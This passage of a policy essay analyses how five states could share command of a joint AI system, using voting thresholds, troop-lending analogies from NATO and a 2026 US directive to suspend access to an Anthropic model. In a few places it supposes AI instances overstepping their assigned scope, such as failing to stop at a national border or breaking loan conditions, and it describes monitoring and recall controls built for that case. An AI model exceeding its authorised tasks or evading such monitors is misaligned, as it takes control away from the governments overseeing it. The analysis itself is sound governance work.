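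NATO deals with the same difficulty in air defence by giving commanders standing authority before any aircraft appears. Members of a joint AI could also approve kinds of task in advance. An operator might be free to test software on closed networks at any time. The operator might need one member's consent to search that member's live network for an intruder, and a vote of all the members to enter a network abroad. These rules would also address most of the Pentagon's objection to calling Anthropic, because the members would have discussed the likely exceptions before anyone was under attack.

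A task can move from one class to another while it is running. For example, an instance chasing an intruder through a Dutch network may trace him to a server in another country. The treaty should specify what the instance does while the members vote. It could keep protecting the Dutch network but stop at the border. Given the test results of 2026, the members would be unwise to rely on the model to recognise the border and stop by itself, so the operator should block the route to the foreign server until the vote is over.

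Advance approvals should also expire, because the model will change. Members might allow an operator to "secure hospital software" when the current version can only find flaws and report them. A year later, a new version might be able to rewrite the software and install it in every hospital overnight. The same approval would then cover far more than the members had discussed.

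## A worked case of five states tasking a shared AI

This example uses five imaginary states, A to E, to show how the three designs for sharing control would work. The states jointly own an AI system that can run 10,000 instances at once in a data centre in A. Each state's share of the capacity and of the votes matches its share of the funding.

| State | Share | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| A (host) | 40% | 4,000 |
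| B | 20% | 2,000 |
| C | 15% | 1,500 |
| D | 15% | 1,500 |
| E | 10% | 1,000 |

Under national allotments, each state tasks its own instances of the AI and can lend them to a joint operator. Under council command, the states vote on tasks. Under host custody, state A decides which tasks the AI does.

Over a year, hackers attack the members' power grids, and the members ask the AI to defend the grids. The operator then wants to disable the hackers' servers abroad, which B and D forbid. Later, A uses the AI for its own intelligence work over C's objection, and C leaves.

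### Defending the power grids

All five governments want the AI to help, so every design can supply 10,000 instances. With allotments, each government lends its share separately. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each lends its whole share, though a real government would probably keep some instances for its hospitals or tax office.

Under a council, the members vote once, which is quick only if they can meet at short notice. Under host custody, A could start within minutes, but its staff would work inside the other four countries' grid networks. Those governments might hesitate to let them in, so host custody could turn out to be slow even though it looks like the fastest design.

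A government that lends troops to NATO states the force, the degree of authority and its conditions. B's message to the joint operator could follow the same pattern:

- **Capacity:** 2,000 instances, including any that they start themselves, and no more than a fifth of the data centre's computing time.
- **Degree:** operational control. The operator may move the instances between jobs that serve the purpose below. It may not retrain the model or separate the instances from the systems that monitor them.
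- **Purpose:** finding and removing intruders in the members' electricity grids, and repairing damaged software.
- **Place:** grid networks in the five member states whose owners have given the operator access.
- **Period:** 06:00 on 1 March to 06:00 on 31 March. The loan ends sooner if the operator installs a new version of the model.
- **Caveats:** no instance may enter, change or disable a computer outside those networks. An engineer at the grid company must approve any action that could cut off electricity.
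- **Delegation:** the operator may let a grid company assign tasks to particular instances, on the same conditions.
- **Reporting:** the operator sends B a summary every day, and reports within 15 minutes if an instance breaks a condition or tries to. B's auditors may read the full task log.
- **Recall:** B may take the instances back at any time without giving a reason. The operator has one hour to hand over their work, but must stop them at once if B reports a danger.

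The hour of the handover matters because an instance might be halfway through changing a substation's settings. NATO doctrine allows one force to replace another by "relief-in-place", and the operator could do the same by having one of D's instances take over the substation before B's instance stops.

The operator would hold five such messages, perhaps each with its own caveats. If D barred its instances from nuclear power stations, the operator would have to send another member's instances there. A council could issue almost the same message in its own name, but B would then need to win a vote to get its 2,000 instances back.

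### Disabling the attackers' servers

On the tenth day, the operator traces the hackers to servers in a country outside the group and asks to disable the servers. None of the messages covers this, so the operator needs new authority. A, C and E agree, but B and D refuse.

| Rule | Calculation | Instances for the new task |
|---|---|---|
| National allotments | 10,000 − 2,000 − 1,500 | 6,500 |
| Council, unanimity | B and D refuse | 0 |
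| Council, 60 per cent of votes | 40 + 15 + 10 = 65, which is enough | 10,000 |
| Council, two-thirds of votes | 65 is less than 66.7 | 0 |
| Host custody | A agrees | Up to 10,000 |

Allotments would let A, C and E act while the 3,500 instances from B and D went on defending the grids. But withholding those 3,500 might make no difference to the attack, because disabling a few servers may take only a handful of instances that find the right flaw. B and D would also share the risk of retaliation, so they would have good reason to demand a common vote on attacks abroad even if the members divided everything else.

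The vote then depends heavily on the threshold. A would probably want two-thirds, because nothing could then pass without its support. At 60 per cent, the other four states have exactly enough votes to overrule it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how states might vote on rules built into AI chips, expects major states to insist on a blocking share. Without one, other states could combine to slow down the type of chip or model that one state relies on, or to force a leading developer to share its technology.

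E should prefer the 60 per cent threshold. The other four states can vote in 16 different combinations, and E's vote would change the result in three of them at 60 per cent but in only one at two-thirds. At 60 per cent, E is decisive as often as C or D, which each paid 50 per cent more. A's vote is decisive in 11 combinations at 60 per cent and nine at two-thirds, so the threshold that gives A a veto also makes it harder for A to get its own proposals through.

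A higher threshold does not always hurt small members. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) calculated how often each country's vote could be decisive at the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes. When the threshold rises from 50 to 85 per cent, Mexico's share of the decisive positions rises from 1.66 to 2.33 per cent. The American share falls from 23.26 to 2.90 per cent, even though the United States can then block a decision alone. Governments negotiating over an AI would need to repeat this calculation with their own voting shares.

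### When a caveat becomes a veto

B's caveat removes only 2,000 instances from the attack on the servers. This works because the members can divide the instances, which isn't true of everything they share.

Suppose the model refuses to disable other people's servers, and the members would have to retrain it to make it comply. Retraining changes the model for all five members, so B's objection would either block the retraining for everyone or have no effect. Germany could similarly have stopped the AWACS flights over Turkey in 2003 by withdrawing its crew members.

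Suppose each member independently bars one task in ten. If a task needs all five to agree, the probability that it goes ahead is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Each additional member multiplies that probability by 0.9. If the members instead divide the capacity, each withholds its share from one task in ten, so on average 90 per cent of the capacity is available however many members there are.

| Members | Tasks that can go ahead if all must agree | Average capacity available under allotments |
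|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 9 | 39% | 90% |
| 32 (as in NATO) | 3% | 90% |

On these assumptions, the two-member Executive Council that Scher and colleagues proposed could act four times in five, but each country it admitted would make action harder. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the United Nations Security Council's voting rules had given it almost no power to act from the beginning, and that enlarging it had reduced that power further.

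Weighted voting avoids most of the deadlock. If each state again refused one task in ten, the five would approve about 96 per cent of tasks at a 60 per cent threshold and 88 per cent at two-thirds. But each approval would also commit the instances of any member that voted against it, which never happens under allotments.

The 59 per cent figure assumes that members decide independently. The five governments could agree on 90 per cent of tasks if they always barred the same ones, but on only 50 per cent if no two of them ever barred the same task. States that choose to build an AI together probably have similar laws and enemies, so they would tend to bar the same tasks, and the true figure would probably be above 59 per cent.

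The average also doesn't show which tasks the members bar. Suppose 80 of every 100 tasks are routine and nobody objects to them, while each member bars half of the other 20. Each member still bars one task in ten. The five would agree on about 81 tasks in 100 rather than 59, but on fewer than one of the 20 contested tasks. If the contested tasks included the urgent ones, the members could rarely use the system when they most needed it.

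Governments also bargain. One that can stop a task for everybody may ask for something in return for its consent, or give way because its allies are angry. In *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, the economist Leech (2002) defended an even simpler method, which assumes that every member is equally likely to vote yes or no. He meant it as a way to compare voting rules, not to describe how governments behave. By that method, unanimity lets five states act in one of 32 cases, compared with nine under a two-thirds rule and 13 under a 60 per cent rule. The ranking of the rules is more reliable than any of the percentages.

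### A uses the system for itself

In the summer, A's intelligence service wants to spend a month searching intercepted messages. C objects because some of them belong to its citizens.

Under allotments, A can use its own 4,000 instances and C cannot stop it, unless the members have agreed on common rules against such work. The countries that share C-17 transport aircraft accept a similar arrangement. They can fly "essentially anything they want", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, provided the wing's commander considers the mission safe for the crew and aircraft. They can also trade flying hours, according to USAFE, the US Air Force's command in Europe. If A and E made a similar trade, A would have 5,000 instances and C would still have no say.

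A council would give C a hearing, but C could block the work alone only if the council required unanimity. With a 60 per cent threshold, A would need the support of either B or both D and E. With a two-thirds threshold, it would need B and either D or E. Under host custody, A would need no one's permission.

But A also controls the building, whichever design the treaty adopts. On 12 June 2026, the American government showed how quickly a host can use such power. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way of getting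 round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Access returned after about two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The policy writer Leicht argued in *The Moonshot* (2026) that Washington had acted for domestic reasons without seriously considering the effect on its allies.

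Those allies were customers, with no vote and no treaty. C would have both, so cutting it off would do A more political damage. But allotments could make a cut-off easier to carry out. Anthropic shut out Americans too because it did not try to separate its users by nationality. A data centre with national allotments already separates them that way, so A could switch off C's 1,500 instances and keep its own running.

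### C leaves

C decides that it no longer wants to take part. It can recall any lent instances within an hour, but leaving the project would also end its votes, its duties and its access to future models. The treaty might reasonably require a year's notice before a state leaves, as the North Atlantic Treaty does.

If C takes its chips, or the project shuts them down, 8,500 instances remain. If the members then share out C's votes in proportion to their own, A has 47 per cent, B 24, D 18 and E 12, after rounding. That changes two earlier results:

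- A and E together now have 58.8 per cent, so they could no longer approve the attack on the servers at a 60 per cent threshold. Under allotments they would have 5,000 instances for it.
- B, D and E together have 52.9 per cent, so they can no longer overrule A at that threshold. C left because of A's behaviour, and its departure gives A a veto.

An early departure can also delay a project. Denmark, Slovakia and Latvia withdrew from the C-17 programme before it started, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That left the others with 3,100 flying hours a year, but their contract required at least 3,500. The programme later ran on 3,165 hours a year, so the partners evidently accepted a smaller total.

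What C can take with it depends on how the members receive the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an allied project led by the United States, describes how users could reach the model over a network connection or the project could transfer it to a licensed body in each country. The other members could close C's connection, but if C had a copy, they would have to trust C to delete it.

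Some projects plan to let members keep what they build. Project Tapestry, a consortium that the AI Alliance (2026) is organising, plans to pool data, computing power and money while each participant controls its own derivative model. India could presumably leave with a model adapted to its languages. This arrangement makes leaving easy, but it would work badly for a model that can attack power grids, because the remaining members could not stop a former partner from using it.

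Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, but its plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders makes one necessary. With five founders, a two-thirds rule means that four must agree to decrypt the weights. If C left and kept its part, any one of the four remaining members could block decryption. The project would need to encrypt the weights again, issue new parts and destroy the old encrypted copies.

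C may also want its money back. If the members had spent €10 billion on machines that had since lost half their value, C's share would be worth €750 million, not counting the model. C's engineers would go home with knowledge that nobody could take back. The model would still reflect C's data unless the others trained a new one.

Leicht considers a coalition of middle powers, such as the EU, Canada and Australia, that builds its own frontier AI without the United States. Washington could offer one of them data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for dropping out. He therefore suggests making it hard to leave by committing most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance, so that members cannot simply withdraw them.

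That would protect the members who stay but weaken each member's right of recall. The treaty could keep both protections by letting C stop its own instances at any time while holding C's money in the project for a fixed number of years. C could then immediately refuse to take part in a task, but it could not bankrupt the project by leaving.

### Who decides

| Event | National allotments | Council command | Host custody |
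|---|---|---|---|
| Defending the grids | Each member, for its own share | The council, with all five in favour | A, if the others open their networks |
| Disabling the servers | A, C and E, with 6,500 instances | The council, which approves at 60 per cent but refuses at two-thirds or under unanimity | A |
| A's intelligence work, over C's objection | A, with its own 4,000 instances and any it borrows | The council, where C can block it alone only under unanimity | A |
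| C leaving | C, which keeps any chips it owns | C decides to go, and the treaty or the council settles repayment | C decides to go, and A decides what access it keeps |
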